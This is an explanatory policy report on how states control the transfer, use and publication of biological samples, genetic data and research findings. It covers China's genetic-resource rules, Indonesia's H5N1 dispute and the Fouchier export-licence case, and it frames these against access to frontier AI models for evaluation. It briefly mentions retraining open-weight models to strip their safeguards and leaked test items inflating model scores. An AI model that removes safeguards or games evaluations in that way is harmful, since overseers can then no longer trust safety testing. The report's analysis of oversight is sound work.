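# State control of research samples, data and publications, and what it offers for access to frontier AI evaluations

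## What governments control: samples, data, findings and models

Governments control scientific research at several stages before publication. Health ministries decide whether blood and tissue may go abroad, data protection authorities decide who may work with patient records, and trade departments license the export of sensitive techniques. In a few cases, officials have read a scientist's manuscript before the journal could print it. In recent years some governments have also begun to test the most capable AI models, which raises similar questions about who may examine a model and who may publish the results.

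These powers usually sit in separate laws and separate offices, and an official who holds one of them may hold none of the others.

### Three decisions

A state can decide whether a sample, dataset, finding or model may leave its holder's custody or the country (transfer), who may use it and for what purpose (use), and what people may say about it afterwards (publication).

One official letter can cover transfer, use and publication, so the three are easy to confuse. Malawi's 2007 policy on human biological specimens illustrates the differences. According to *National ethics guidance in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a review of such policies, the rule on transfer let researchers send specimens abroad only in exceptional circumstances, for instance when the technology for a test did not exist in Malawi and nobody could bring it in. The policy also required a written agreement stating how the specimens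 would be used and how long the recipient would keep them, which is mostly a rule about use. Neither rule determines what the recipient may publish.

Each decision can also arise on its own. A hospital can let an approved researcher use patient records without transferring them, by having the researcher analyse them inside a closed computer system and take away only the results. In 2012 the Dutch government required an export licence for a manuscript about bird flu, although no one was exporting the virus itself.

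Transferring a tube of blood means moving it, but the term is less clear for a file, because a scientist in one country can read a record on a server in another. Legislators have to decide whether reading the record counts as sending it.

### Four things, and whether anyone can get them back

A mistaken decision about transfer matters less if somebody can reverse it. Samples, data, written findings and AI models differ a good deal in how reversible these decisions are.

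A blood sample is in one place at a time, and testing uses it up. The laboratory that received it can send back what is left or destroy it in front of a witness. Recall is therefore possible if somebody knows where the sample is, but often nobody does. *Ethical considerations for biobanking and use of genomics data in Africa* lists, among the problems that studies reported, that local researchers could not account for samples they had exported. Recall also comes too late once a laboratory has sequenced the sample's DNA, because the sequence then exists as data, separate from the sample.

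Anyone who holds data can copy it exactly and at almost no cost. The recipient can promise to delete a file, but the sender can rarely check. Records that are harmless individually can also add up to a sensitive collection. In *Balancing openness and control*, an issue brief for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, Thibaut (2026) explains that Chinese regulators are more likely to class health data as important to national security when it covers millions of patients or links the records of several hospitals.

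A written finding is as easy to copy as data, and people who have read how an experiment works can remember it whatever happens to the paper. A journal can retract an article to tell readers not to rely on it, but existing copies remain. A state that wants to keep a finding from spreading therefore has to act before publication, because afterwards it can only punish the disclosure.

AI models fall at both ends of the scale. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which it acquires in training. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let outsiders send in questions. Outsiders then get answers but not the model, and the developer can cut off their access. Or the developer can make the model "open-weight" by putting the weights online for anyone to download, after which no one can undo the release. The *International AI Safety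 Report 2026* (2026) explains that a hosting site can take down its copy, which will stop many casual users, but a determined person will find another, can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and need never install the developer's fixes. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists testing for worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining, among its priorities. A thief could also release weights that a developer meant to keep private, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of stolen weights up to December 2025.

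The evaluation data for a model comprise the tasks, the access to the model, the transcripts, the scores and any internal information the developer has shared. The developer can switch off the access. The tasks can be copied like any other files, and a leak spoils them because a model trained on the test questions will score better than it should. Internal information is the hardest to retrieve because people remember it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

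### Frontier models and the bodies that test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, so a model can drop out of the category without anybody changing it.

A third-party evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's safety claims. Research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research and government institutes do this work.

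The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for the US Commerce Department. In 2026 it became CAISSI. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The centre stopped publishing its research the same year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

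The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does similar work for the British government and publishes many of its results. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the name change, described the science as too young for the institute's tests to certify any system as safe.

### Reasons for control

Research is dual use when it has both a peaceful use and a use in weapons or other serious harm. A study of how a virus passes between animals can help people develop vaccines or deliberately start an epidemic. An AI system that finds weaknesses in software can help the software's owner fix them or an attacker exploit them. Fear of misuse is one reason governments control research, even when no one doubts the researchers' motives.

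A separate reason to control data is to protect the privacy of the people in it. Thibaut notes that Chinese law counts medical information as sensitive because a leak could harm a patient's dignity or safety.

Governments that claim sovereignty over samples and data tend to claim their economic value too. In 2007 Indonesia refused to share samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus without a binding agreement on benefits and intellectual property. *Challenges in biobank governance in Sub-Saharan Africa* discusses this case alongside the reluctance of many communities to give foreign researchers human tissue after past exploitation. According to Thibaut, China's official doctrine has since 2020 treated data as a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology.

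Commercial secrecy matters most for AI. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to infer something about its size and design. Competitors would like to have that information. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to see far more than they do now, accept that many of the details are legitimately confidential.

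The last reason, political reputation, rarely appears in a statute. A finding can embarrass a government or an industry it favours. Two former government officials said in 2026 that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and ABC News reported that some critics worried the centre's findings could be altered or muted to please the tech industry. Their worry doesn't prove a motive, and proof would be hard to find because an official who wants to suppress a finding to avoid embarrassment can always give another reason.

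The reason for a control matters because a control that suits one reason can be useless for another. Suppose a hospital wants to send ten thousand genetic records abroad. If the concern is privacy, the hospital can reduce it by removing the names or letting the foreign researchers work on the hospital's own computers. If the concern is that a foreign company will patent a test and sell it back at a high price, removing the names doesn't help, but a contract about patents and prices might help a lot. If the concern is that the records could be used to make a weapon, the ministry will want to know who the recipients are and what else they work on. The reasons also expire at different times. A trade secret may be out of date in a year, while a diagnosis can embarrass a patient for life.

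A mismatch between a control and its stated reason means that officials either drafted the rule badly or had some further reason for it. Vague rules make such mismatches hard to detect. Thibaut finds that Chinese legislators deliberately left "important data" undefined so that regulators could judge case by case. An applicant refused under such a rule may never learn which concern to address.

### Licence, notification, contract and advice

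A state, or someone acting with its encouragement, can exert control through four kinds of instrument. The quickest way to tell them apart is by what happens when nobody replies.

| Instrument | What the researcher has to do | If no reply comes | If the researcher disregards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Apply, and wait for permission | The researcher may not proceed | Usually an offence |
| Duty to notify | Tell the authority, usually beforehand | The researcher may proceed, sometimes after a fixed wait | A penalty for the failure to notify |
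| Contract term | Keep a promise to the other party | Depends on the wording | A claim for breach, or no further access |
| Non-binding advice | Consider it | Nothing follows | No legal penalty |

Only the licence gives the state a veto by default. A contract binds only its parties, so if a laboratory abroad breaches it by passing a sample to a second laboratory, the second has no obligations under it. Governments often combine the instruments to cover such gaps, as Malawi did when it required both a permitted ground for export and an agreement with the recipient.

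Brundage and colleagues report that frontier AI developers usually give outsiders access to non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, and can influence the scope, timing and publication of the resulting work. A government body may be in much the same position. NIST describes CAISI's agreements with developers as voluntary, so in that role CAISI is closer to a contracting party than to a licensing office.

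Advice is legally the weakest of the four, but a university that depends on a ministry for funding may not feel free to ignore the ministry's advice.

### One study, from blood sample to journal article

Suppose doctors at a hospital in a poor country want to know why a standard tuberculosis drug fails in some patients. They plan to take blood from 400 people and send it to a university abroad, because the hospital cannot sequence DNA. This arrangement is common. *Collection and use of human materials during TB clinical research* lists inadequate local capacity, quality assurance and lower cost among the usual reasons for exporting samples. An authority could stop the study at any of the points below, though a given country may not have all of these rules.

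1. *Before the first needle.* An ethics committee reads the plan and the consent form. If the form does not mention storage abroad, the committee can refuse approval, since some donors would rather their blood stayed at home.

2. *The agreement.* The hospital and the university draw up a material transfer agreement, the contract that sets what the recipient of a sample may do with it and may publish. The ministry can hold up the study until it likes the terms. Even the right signatory may be in doubt. At a workshop on African genomics that *Ethical issues in genomic research on the African continent* describes, participants asked whether samples belong to the donor, the research group, the institution or the country.

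3. *The border.* The ministry can refuse an export licence, as it could under China's rules on human genetic resources, and the blood then stays in the hospital freezer. The destination country may want an import permit too, because blood can carry infection.

4. *The patient records.* The sequences mean little without the clinical histories, so a file has to follow the tubes. A data authority can block it even though the health ministry has let the blood go. In China one health data set can fall under the privacy law and the data security laws together, with separate obligations under each.

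5. *The visiting student.* A doctoral student from a third country joins the analysis. If the technique is on a control list, teaching it to her may require a licence, although she and the equipment are in the same room. This is unlikely for a tuberculosis study and a live possibility for some other pathogens.

6. *Sharing with others.* The funder requires the team to make samples and data available for further research, as the funders of the AWI-Gen genomics project in Africa did. The export licence may forbid exactly that. If the data goes into a secure research environment instead, a committee decides who gets in, and staff inspect each result before it comes out.

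7. *The manuscript.* The hospital may have a contractual right to read the draft. The ministry may have a legal right to approve it. A security agency may have no right at all and still advise the authors to cut a paragraph. The authors might receive three very similar letters, only one of which they can lawfully ignore.

No authority can stop the article once the journal has published it, but the government still has leverage over its authors. They will want blood samples from another 400 patients, and a ministry decides whether those samples may leave the country, even if it has no power over journals.

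## Permission to send research samples abroad

A Chinese hospital that wants to send blood to a foreign university for research needs approval from the National Health Commission, China's health ministry. The university may not collect the blood itself. If the team later wants to publish the patients' DNA sequences, it must first report the plan and hand over a copy of the data. China's controls on human samples are the most fully documented of any country's, and they extend from collecting a sample to publishing the findings.

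### From the interim measures to the 2026 rules

Chinese law uses the term "human genetic resources" for human material containing genes and for the genetic information derived from it. Nye and Sun, in *Beijing's Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data*, trace the controls to interim measures of 1998, in which the government claimed sovereignty over these resources and required approval to collect them, export them or use them in international projects. The interim measures lasted nearly 21 years, according to *Analysis of China's New Regulations for Human Genetic Resources*, a commentary by the law firm Fieldfisher.

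The State Council, China's cabinet, replaced the earlier rules in 2019, some months after He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited. Nye and Sun believe the scandal strengthened the leadership's wish for central control. The new regulation covered genetic information as well as physical samples. The Biosecurity Law of 2021 then made it a statutory duty to report such information before giving it to foreigners. Nye and Sun say foreign offenders can be fined up to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

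The Ministry of Science and Technology ran the system at first, and in May 2023 it issued detailed implementing rules, the *人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则* (2023). The State Council transferred the system to the National Health Commission with effect from 1 May 2024. *《人类遗传资源管理条例》再次修订* (顾, 尤 and colleagues, 2024) points out that the leadership had already set out this transfer in a reorganisation plan of March 2023, two months before the ministry issued its rules.

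On 8 May 2026 the new regulator, the National Health Commission, published a draft revision for comment, *人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则（征求意见稿）*. The final rules followed on 11 November and took effect the same day. *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, confirms that foreigners may not collect or keep Chinese samples in China, that they need a Chinese partner for research, and that both the joint project and the export of material require the commission's approval.

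The draft is a much fuller guide to the procedure, but the commission revised it. The draft had 60 articles, while the final rules have 61, according to 李 (2026) in *新修订《人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则》公布*, a Chinese summary also written for Xinhua. Deadlines or required documents may therefore differ in the version now in force.

### Serum, urine and a sequence without a sample

The State Council's *中华人民共和国人类遗传资源管理条例* (2019) defines genetic material as organs, tissues, cells and the like that contain the human genome or genes, and genetic information as data produced by using such material. Read literally, the second definition includes a cholesterol reading, since a laboratory gets it from a blood sample. The science ministry dealt with this in 2023 by excluding clinical, imaging, protein and metabolic data.

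Serum, the liquid left after blood has clotted and the clot and blood cells have been removed, is a harder case because it still contains fragments of DNA from dead cells, which a sequencing machine can read. Under the 2019 wording, a cautious hospital lawyer could well have decided that serum does "contain genes" and applied for a permit. The 2026 draft lists whole blood, tissue, semen, spinal fluid and all types of cells as genetic material, and leaves out other secretions, body fluids and swabs that contain no cells. Serum would therefore not need the permit, despite its DNA fragments.

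Urine usually contains a few cells shed from the urinary tract. The draft's wording sets no minimum number of cells, so urine would count as genetic material until a technician removes the cells with a centrifuge.

The draft also covers genetic material derived from anything on its list. Whole blood is on the list and serum is not, but serum comes from whole blood. On one reading, then, a hospital could freely export a tube of serum but would need a permit for DNA extracted from that same tube. Excluding serum makes sense because it spares ordinary antibody and hormone tests from paperwork, but it also lets the DNA in serum leave the country without a permit. This gap matters in practice because prenatal tests work by reading fragments of fetal DNA from the cell-free part of the mother's blood.

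A DNA sequence sent abroad as a file counts as information, so it needs no export permit or customs certificate, but the Chinese owner of the data has to report the transfer and supply a backup copy. The draft excludes a diagnosis on its own as clinical data, but the same diagnosis counts as genetic information once somebody links it to the patient's sequence. A sequence read from exported serum would also count, even though the serum itself did not. The science ministry's ethical guidelines of May 2026 also cover data from bodily fluids and secretions if the data directly reflect a person's genes, according to Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines to regulate human genetic data research*.

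### An application for 400 blood samples

Suppose the hospital with the 400 tuberculosis patients is in China and the university is in Britain. Under the draft, the application would go as follows.

The university must apply jointly with a Chinese partner, which may be a research institute, a university, a medical institution or a company, so the hospital qualifies. Both vouch for the accuracy of what they submit. Setting up a subsidiary in Shanghai would not remove the need for a partner, because under the draft, an institution counts as foreign if foreigners hold half or more of its shares, votes or similar interests.

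Drawing the blood needs no separate permit, because the commission requires one only for population studies of more than 10,000 people and for listed groups of special genetic interest, such as families in which a hereditary disease has appeared over three generations. If a joint project involves such a collection, the project's approval covers it.

The application for the joint project consists of proof that the applicants are legal entities, a research plan, the consent form, the ethics approval and a cooperation agreement stating how the partners will divide the benefits. Because the blood will leave the country, the partners also supply an agreement on leftover samples and proof that the hospital obtained the blood lawfully. Ethics committees in both countries should review the study. If the university cannot get a review at home, it can state in writing that it accepts the Chinese committee's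 opinion.

The university can get the blood only if its agreement with the hospital gives the hospital's researchers a substantial part in the study from beginning to end. The university must also open all records and data to the hospital and give it a backup of them.

If something is missing from the file, the commission has five working days to list everything the applicants need to add. Once it has accepted the file, it has 20 working days to decide, and one of its heads can extend this by ten, for a maximum of six weeks. That maximum doesn't include time spent on technical assessment, which the commission gives to experts it picks at random from a pool, and the draft sets no limit on how long they may take. If the commission refuses, it has to give reasons, and the applicants may ask for administrative review or go to court.

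If the commission never replies to an application, the blood can't be sent abroad. The draft reverses this rule for renewals. Partners who ask for an extension at least 30 working days before a permit expires may treat it as granted if no decision arrives in time.

After approval, the commission issues an export certificate, which the hospital uses to clear the blood through customs. The partners can cover both the project and the shipment in one application. If export control law applies to the sample, for instance because it contains a listed pathogen, the hospital has to comply with that law as well.

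The permit covers only the study in the application. If the university later wants to use the leftover blood for research on diabetes, the partners must ask the commission again. They need only give written notice to add a few patients. Within six months of the permit's expiry, the partners report jointly on what happened to the samples, what the study found and who owns the results.

A drug company can avoid most of this by keeping the blood samples in China. If it runs a trial to get a product approved for the Chinese market, and Chinese hospitals collect the samples and laboratories in China test them, it must file the trial with the commission but needs no permit. If no genetic information leaves the country either, the commission should normally confirm the filing on the working day it arrives. Foreign companies therefore have a strong reason to hire a laboratory in China and avoid an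 assessment of uncertain length, whether or not the rule's drafters intended that.

### What the permit counts show

Song, Liu and Meng (2025), in *Statistic tells*, counted the permits that the science ministry and the health commission published between January 2021 and December 2024. The totals cover permits for collection, preservation, export and international cooperation.

| Year | All permits | Share for international cooperation |
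|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,690 | 64% |
| 2022 | 6,900 | 69% |
| 2023 | 5,382 | 72% |
| 2024 | 2,214 | 85% |

The total fell by 59 per cent in 2024, although the abstract gives 58.4 per cent, which doesn't quite match the yearly figures. Song and colleagues attribute the fall to the implementing rules of 2023. These removed clinical, imaging, protein and metabolic data from the system, and a team with approval for a joint project no longer needed a second permit for collection. As this explanation would predict, collection permits fell most steeply, from 1,427 to 251. The fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that China was closing its laboratories to foreigners.

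Merging permits can explain why collection permits disappeared and why international permits made up a growing share of the total, but not why the number of international permits fell from 3,853 to 1,871 in a single year. Many projects may no longer have needed a permit, because they involved only data that the rules had stopped covering or were trials that now needed only a filing. There may also have been fewer joint projects. The counts don't distinguish between these possibilities.

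Export permits are very rare in the data, with one in 2022 and ten in each of the next two years. These counts are a poor measure of how many samples left the country, because the 2019 regulation already allowed partners to have a shipment approved as part of a joint project. The published permit records also omit the applicants' names and the destinations.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that they depend on the ministries to publish complete records, and that their series has no baseline from before 2021. A more basic problem is that permits record only successful applications, so counting them cannot show how many applicants the ministries refused, how long the others waited, or how many foreign teams were put off by the procedure and went to another country. The critics of export approval worry most about these people.

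The study also found no administrative penalties between 2021 and 2024, compared with eight from 2015 to 2020. In one of the earlier cases, the ministry revoked two permits held by the drug company AstraZeneca over an unauthorised transfer of leftover samples. Revocations rose from 203 in 2023 to 236 in 2024, which Song and colleagues attribute to holders who checked their own compliance and gave up their permits.

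### A copy for the state before publication

Publishing genetic data makes the data available to foreigners, so researchers who publish must also report the release and supply a backup. Under the draft, the Chinese owner of the data tells the commission why it wants to release them, who will receive them, what backup it has made and what risks it sees. The owner must notify the commission but does not need a permit from it, so Song and colleagues leave these filings out of their study. The commission does not assess the article's conclusions. Publication may still involve other checks. Nye and Sun mention security reviews for some genetic resources, and Chinese institutions separately check manuscripts for state secrets.

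There are two exemptions. A team does not have to report data that are already public. Partners in an approved project may also exchange the data it produces if their agreement allows joint use and their application named the foreign recipient. Nye and Sun note that the requirement to name the recipient is new, so the draft was stricter than the 2023 rules on this point.

Article 39 of the draft covered journal articles and conferences. Researchers were to submit their data to the China National Center for Bioinformation, a state data centre in Beijing, before the publication or conference, and the submission would count as the report. Nye and Sun read this as an order to deposit data, meant to widen the state's access to genetic information. *重磅！人遗监管释放松绑信号* (顾, 郑 and colleagues, 2026), which lawyers wrote for readers including drug companies and hospitals, lists academic disclosure among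 the points on which the draft relaxed the rules.

The text supports both readings. The article's heading describes a simplified procedure, and one upload is less work than a report with a risk assessment. But the wording is mandatory, and it isn't clear that an author could have chosen the ordinary report instead. In any case, the state was already entitled to a backup under the ordinary procedure, so the draft would mainly have changed where the copy went. It would have gone into a collection that, by Nye and Sun's figures, passed 100 petabytes in February 2026.

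It is unclear whether the final rules kept this duty. 李 reports that the chapter on exports and outgoing information contains "simplified procedures", which may mean the deposit route. The phrase could equally mean the combined approval of a project and its shipment, which is in the same chapter of the draft. Neither that summary nor Xinhua's English report mentions the data centre, so this evidence doesn't support citing deposit there as current law. The older duty to report and supply a backup applies either way, because it rests on the Biosecurity Law.

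Requiring a backup in Beijing works well as a way to ensure that Chinese institutions hold whatever data foreign ones hold. It is a poor control on misuse abroad, because it doesn't stop foreign readers from downloading the data. It also gives the state a growing archive of genetic data from patients who may have thought they were agreeing to a study of tuberculosis.

### The blood smugglers

The largest known breach had little to do with research. According to *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, Guangzhou Customs broke up a network in 2025 that had smuggled pregnant women's blood out of the country. The network had operated in 23 of China's provincial-level regions, exported more than 100,000 samples and taken in over 30 million yuan, or about 300 yuan ($45) a sample.

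Global Times does not say what the samples were for, but an earlier case described by Song and colleagues suggests they may have been for fetal sex testing. In that case, a court convicted a defendant who had organised the collection of pregnant women's blood between 2019 and 2022 and sent it to Hong Kong, where laboratories carried out the tests.

The newspaper reports the 2025 case alongside a warning from the Ministry of State Security that foreign organisations collect Chinese blood under cover of tourism, research and medical testing. The warning may be justified, but the case is poor evidence for it, because the report mentions no research team or foreign government, and the prices suggest a business with paying customers.

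The case shows that customs officers can find a large smuggling operation, but this one had moved more than 100,000 samples before they stopped it. Permits restrain only people who apply for them. Hospitals with reputations and future projects to protect will apply, but smugglers won't, so a stricter procedure for hospitals would not have stopped this operation. Permits are still useful because hospitals hold collections, with years of medical records attached, that no courier could assemble.

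### What a contract can add

Once a sample is lawfully abroad, the exporting state has no officials in the laboratory that holds it, so control depends on the material transfer agreement. This agreement usually identifies the material, limits its use to a stated project and forbids the recipient to pass it on without consent. It also settles who will own any invention and what happens to any leftover material.

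Publication clauses vary widely. In 1995 the US National Institutes of Health published a standard agreement for exchanges between non-profit institutions. It requires the recipient to acknowledge the source of the material in publications, and bars the provider from using the agreement to prevent or delay publication. Companies that supply material often ask to see the manuscript a month or two before submission, so that they can remove their confidential information or file for a patent.

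A provider that discovers a breach may have to sue in a foreign court over a sample that the recipient has already used up. China's procedure partly solves this problem, because the commission will not approve an export until it has seen the cooperation agreement and the terms for leftover samples. A university that breaks its promises therefore risks having its next application refused, as well as a lawsuit. Few ministries in poor countries have the staff to check agreements this way. Governments also used hardly any contracts for influenza viruses for decades.

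### Indonesia's refusal

National laboratories sent influenza viruses to a small number of reference laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO). The reference laboratories identified new strains and passed suitable viruses to vaccine manufacturers. Laboratories shared the viruses freely, on the understanding that everyone would benefit.

Indonesia, where more people had died of H5N1 than in any other country, stopped sending its H5N1 samples abroad around the beginning of 2007. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia had supplied the virus for free but would have to buy the vaccine at the market price, and richer countries might buy the whole supply first.

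She argued, roughly, that a state has authority over the biological resources on its territory, a principle the Convention on Biological Diversity recognised in 1992. Samples from that territory help to make a valuable product, and if the state hands them over unconditionally, it will have nothing to bargain with when the product is scarce. In her view, it may therefore withhold them until it has a binding promise of a share of the product.

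The argument depends only on Indonesia having the samples and being able to refuse to send them, not on its owning the virus. The argument's first step is still open to dispute. The Convention was meant for plants and microbes that countries would want to conserve, and nobody wants to conserve H5N1. The virus also crosses borders in wild birds, which makes it odd for a country to claim ownership.

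The more serious objection is that people might die in the meantime. Reference laboratories compare recent viruses to see whether a strain has become better at infecting humans or resistant to drugs, and whether the vaccine in preparation still matches it. Without samples from Indonesia, which had the most deaths, they could have missed the most important change, and Indonesians would probably have been its first victims. Even a government that is willing to share can do harm by delaying. The Chinese draft therefore provides for emergency approval within five working days of a complete application, which is fast for a ministry but still a long time at the start of an outbreak.

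The reply is that the old arrangement did not protect Indonesians either, because early warning helps a country much less if it cannot get the vaccine. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, rich countries had reserved most of the early vaccine supply through advance contracts, and donated doses reached many poor countries only after the worst had passed. Withholding samples may still have been unsafe, but the people who asked Indonesia to keep sharing were asking it to contribute to a system whose vaccines it could not count on receiving.

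The same reply is much weaker for China, which has its own vaccine and sequencing industries and is unlikely to be left without the medicines developed from its samples. Its case for control rests on security and industrial advantage. Nye and Sun object that the exchange is one-sided, since Chinese researchers can freely use GenBank, the open American sequence archive, while foreigners can't get Chinese data on comparable terms. The United States has restricted bulk transfers of genomic data to China since April 2025, which has narrowed the gap by reducing sharing.

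### From flu viruses to other pathogens

Indonesia's refusal led to four years of negotiation. In 2011, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework at the World Health Assembly. The framework covers influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, and it works through two standard material transfer agreements.

The first agreement applies between laboratories in WHO's network. They should not seek patents on the materials they exchange, and they should acknowledge the scientists who supplied a virus and try to involve them in the resulting papers. The second agreement applies when a virus goes to anyone outside the network, such as a manufacturer. A vaccine maker must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced, or reserving at least 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices.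 Companies that use the network also contribute annually to its costs.

This is much closer to what Supari wanted than to what she had been offered in 2007. But the promises have to be kept only in an influenza pandemic. The 2009 pandemic came too early to test them, and they didn't cover Covid-19 because it is caused by a coronavirus.

Covid-19 also exposed a weakness in any bargain over physical samples. Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and vaccine developers began working from it before they had the virus itself. The 2011 agreements apply to biological materials, so a company that can build its vaccine from a published sequence never needs to sign one. A government that withholds samples therefore has less to bargain with than Indonesia had.

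Member states tried to deal with both gaps through the Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025. It provides for a pathogen access and benefit-sharing system that covers both samples and sequence information for any pathogen with pandemic potential. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produce them, donating at least half of that share and offering the rest at affordable prices.

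The Assembly left the details to an annex: who counts as a participating manufacturer, what users of sequence data must sign, and how to trace a sequence once it is in an open database. It asked negotiators to submit the annex to its May 2026 session. The agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. Even then, the percentages will bind only companies that sign contracts with WHO. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, withdrew from the negotiations in January 2025.

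## When sharing knowledge counts as an export

A laboratory that has a virus's genetic sequence and good instructions for altering it may not need a sample of the virus. Many governments that require a licence to export dangerous pathogens therefore require one to export the instructions too. Lawyers call such exports intangible because only information leaves the country, whether in an email, a telephone call or a training session.

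### Emails, lessons and foreign students

The Australia Group, an informal group of states that has coordinated controls on biological and chemical exports since 1984, decided in 2002 to extend those controls to intangible transfers. The EU has controlled such transfers since 2009 under Regulation 428/2009, as Enemark explains in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (2017). Under that regulation, sending technology electronically to a destination outside the EU counts as an export. "Technology" means specific information needed to develop, produce or use goods. It can be technical data, such as a written protocol, or technical assistance, such as training. If the technology is on the regulation's list, the sender needs a licence from the national government. The EU replaced the regulation in 2021 but kept this scheme.

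US law also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export, called a "deemed export", to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the AI case discussed below, gives the full rule. It would apply to the visiting student in the tuberculosis example if the university were American and the technique controlled, even if she never went home. US permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals, so two students from the same country may need different paperwork to hear the same explanation.

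The deemed export rule is based on the sensible observation that people take what they know with them. But nationality is a rough guide to what someone will do with a technique, and a citizen can email it abroad as easily as a foreigner can.

### Fouchier's ferrets

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, though the true proportion is probably much lower because doctors miss mild cases. By 2011 the virus had spread widely among birds but did not spread easily among people. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. With funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), he studied the question in ferrets, whose airways closely resemble human ones.

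Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* describes the experiment. As few as three mutations allowed the virus to attach to cells in the nose and windpipe, but the ferrets still didn't infect each other easily. The team then transferred virus from the noses of sick ferrets to healthy ones. When Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, he reportedly called this step "something really, really stupid" that someone had talked him into. It produced two more mutations, and the virus began to spread through the air. None of the ferrets that caught it that way died.

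He submitted the paper to *Science*. The journal's editors consulted the NIH, which in October asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, to review it. In December the board unanimously recommended that the authors leave out some details of their methods. It gave the same advice on a similar study that Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had submitted to *Nature*. But in February 2012 most of the flu experts and health officials at a WHO meeting called for full publication. On 30 March, after reading revised manuscripts and hearing the authors' clarifications, the board reversed its advice. A third of its members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, which they thought would make misuse possible in the near term.

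The board could only advise, but the Dutch government had a legal power, and had told parliament so before the board changed its mind. CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) quotes a 7 March letter in which the health minister, Schippers, wrote that sending detailed information about the virus outside the EU required an export permit. Henk Bleker, the state secretary for foreign trade, reportedly thought that refusing a permit could keep the "recipe" out of print. Export control was the only instrument available. According to Arms Control Law, many Dutch officials wanted to block publication outright but had no law that allowed it.

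Fouchier said in April that he would send the manuscript to *Science* without a permit. He said he would never apply for one, because he didn't want to set a precedent. A ministry spokeswoman replied that he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). Officials discussed the risks with scientists and security experts at a closed meeting in The Hague, and Fouchier then applied under protest. Bleker granted the licence on 27 April. In a letter to the lower house that day, included in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), he said he had weighed the American board's favourable advice. *Science* published the paper in June.

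Enemark calls this the first time anyone in Europe had needed an export permit to submit a manuscript to an international journal. Erasmus filed an objection to having had to apply for the permit. The government rejected the objection in December 2012, and Erasmus went to court.

### The state's argument and Fouchier's objections

On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the state. The state's argument has five premises. If all of them are true, Fouchier needed a licence.

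1. *The virus is on the EU list.* The list includes highly pathogenic bird flu viruses of the H5 type. Fouchier didn't deny this, but he thought the list ridiculous as a guide to biological weapons, as he told the reporters of CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. By his reading it omitted H7N9, a bird flu that had killed 43 people in China that year. He may have been right about the list, but his complaint is one for legislators, since a judge can't take a virus off it.

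2. *The manuscript contained technology needed to produce the virus.* Fouchier and two colleagues answered that other scientists had already published methods for making similar viruses, so nobody with bad intentions needed theirs. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, objected that export licences were for tangible items. The regulation plainly covers written technical data, so Pekosz's objection fails as a point of EU law. There is a better one. Nobody needs Fouchier's methods to obtain ordinary H5N1, which is available from sick chickens. Only someone who wants the airborne form needs them. The state therefore has to count the airborne form as a listed virus in its own right, which is reasonable but does not follow from the list alone.

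3. *Submitting the manuscript sends that technology outside the EU.* *Science* is an American journal. Fouchier argued that the US First Amendment would protect it, and that the Dutch could do nothing once he had submitted. This doesn't touch the premise. If anything, it explains why the Dutch wanted to decide before he pressed "send". The premise does have an awkward consequence, though. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist in biosecurity whom Arms Control Law interviewed, observed that an author who publishes in a Dutch journal formally exports nothing, although foreigners may be reading the article within minutes.

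4. *The work was not basic scientific research.* The regulation exempts such research and defines it as work that seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and is "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Fouchier said he had only wanted to understand how the virus spreads between mammals. The court replied that making H5N1 airborne was a practical goal.

5. *The findings were not in the public domain.* The regulation also exempts information that is already public, and Fouchier said his methods were well known. The court found that he had gone beyond them by selecting and describing the particular genetic changes that made the virus transmissible. It took the interest of *Science* as further evidence that the findings were new.

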